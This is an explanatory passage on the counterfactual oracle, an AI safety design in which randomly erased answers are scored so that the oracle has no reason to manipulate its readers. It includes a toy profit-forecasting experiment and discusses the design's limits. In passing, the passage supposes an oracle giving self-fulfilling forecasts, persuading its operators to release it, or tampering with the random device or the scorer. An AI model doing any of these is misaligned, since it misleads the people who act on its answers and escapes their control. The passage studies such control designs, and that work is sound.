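The ambiguity about knowledge and fondness arises because the situation that the score refers to never occurs. A designer can instead base the score on a situation that occurs occasionally, at random. Armstrong had used this idea in an earlier proposal for an *oracle*, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. An oracle can still do harm, because people act on its answers. If it earns points for accurate forecasts, it may give a self-fulfilling forecast. A very capable oracle might find an answer that persuades its operators to release it.

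Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle* to remove both motives. After the oracle has chosen its answer, a random device occasionally triggers an *erasure*. In that case nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true result and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

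**R = I × S(F, o)**

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the operators asked about, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the answer with the best expected score is the expected value of F. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². With this rule, the expected score after an erasure is

E[S | erasure] = −Var(F | erasure) − (E[F | erasure] − o)²

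When an answer is erased, nobody reads it, so neither the mean nor the variance of F depends on o. The oracle can improve its score only by making the last term zero, which it does by answering o = E[F | erasure]. A manipulative answer could influence people only if they read it, and in that case the reward is already zero. If 1 per cent of answers are erased, people can read the other 99 per cent, but the oracle chooses every answer as if nobody would read it.

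Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would make 6 when nobody read the forecast, an oracle rewarded for correctly predicting the actual profit could forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6. When people read this, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased, but not when people read them.

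An oracle that forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast is a poor tool for an investor who wants to know what the profit will actually be. It is much better for warnings. If it forecasts that a flood would kill 300 people without a warning, the town has the information it needs and can evacuate so that nobody dies.

The tests run after erasures limit how good the oracle's answers can be. An oracle asked whether a new drug works learns nothing useful unless somebody tries the drug after the answer has been erased. It also learns slowly, because if answers are erased 1 per cent of the time, it gets feedback on only one question in 100. The argument also assumes that the oracle can't influence the random device or deceive the automatic scorer.

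The operators also have to avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expects them to do this, it will forecast what happens when people read the second oracle's answer, rather than what happens in a world without oracles. A similar problem could arise with only one oracle. A town that is used to getting a flood forecast every spring might evacuate as a precaution if none arrived. The oracle would then correctly predict few deaths without a forecast, and the town would read this prediction and stay at home.

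Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that doesn't need real erasures. In *counterfactual planning*, the agent chooses its action in a model that deliberately differs from the real world, called the planning world, and then carries out that action in the real one. Holtman's oracle has erasures only in its planning world, so the operators never lose an answer. But I think this gives up the advantage of random erasures, since real ones provide data about what people do when they have no answer. For example, if a town has received a forecast every spring, its records don't show what it would have done without one.
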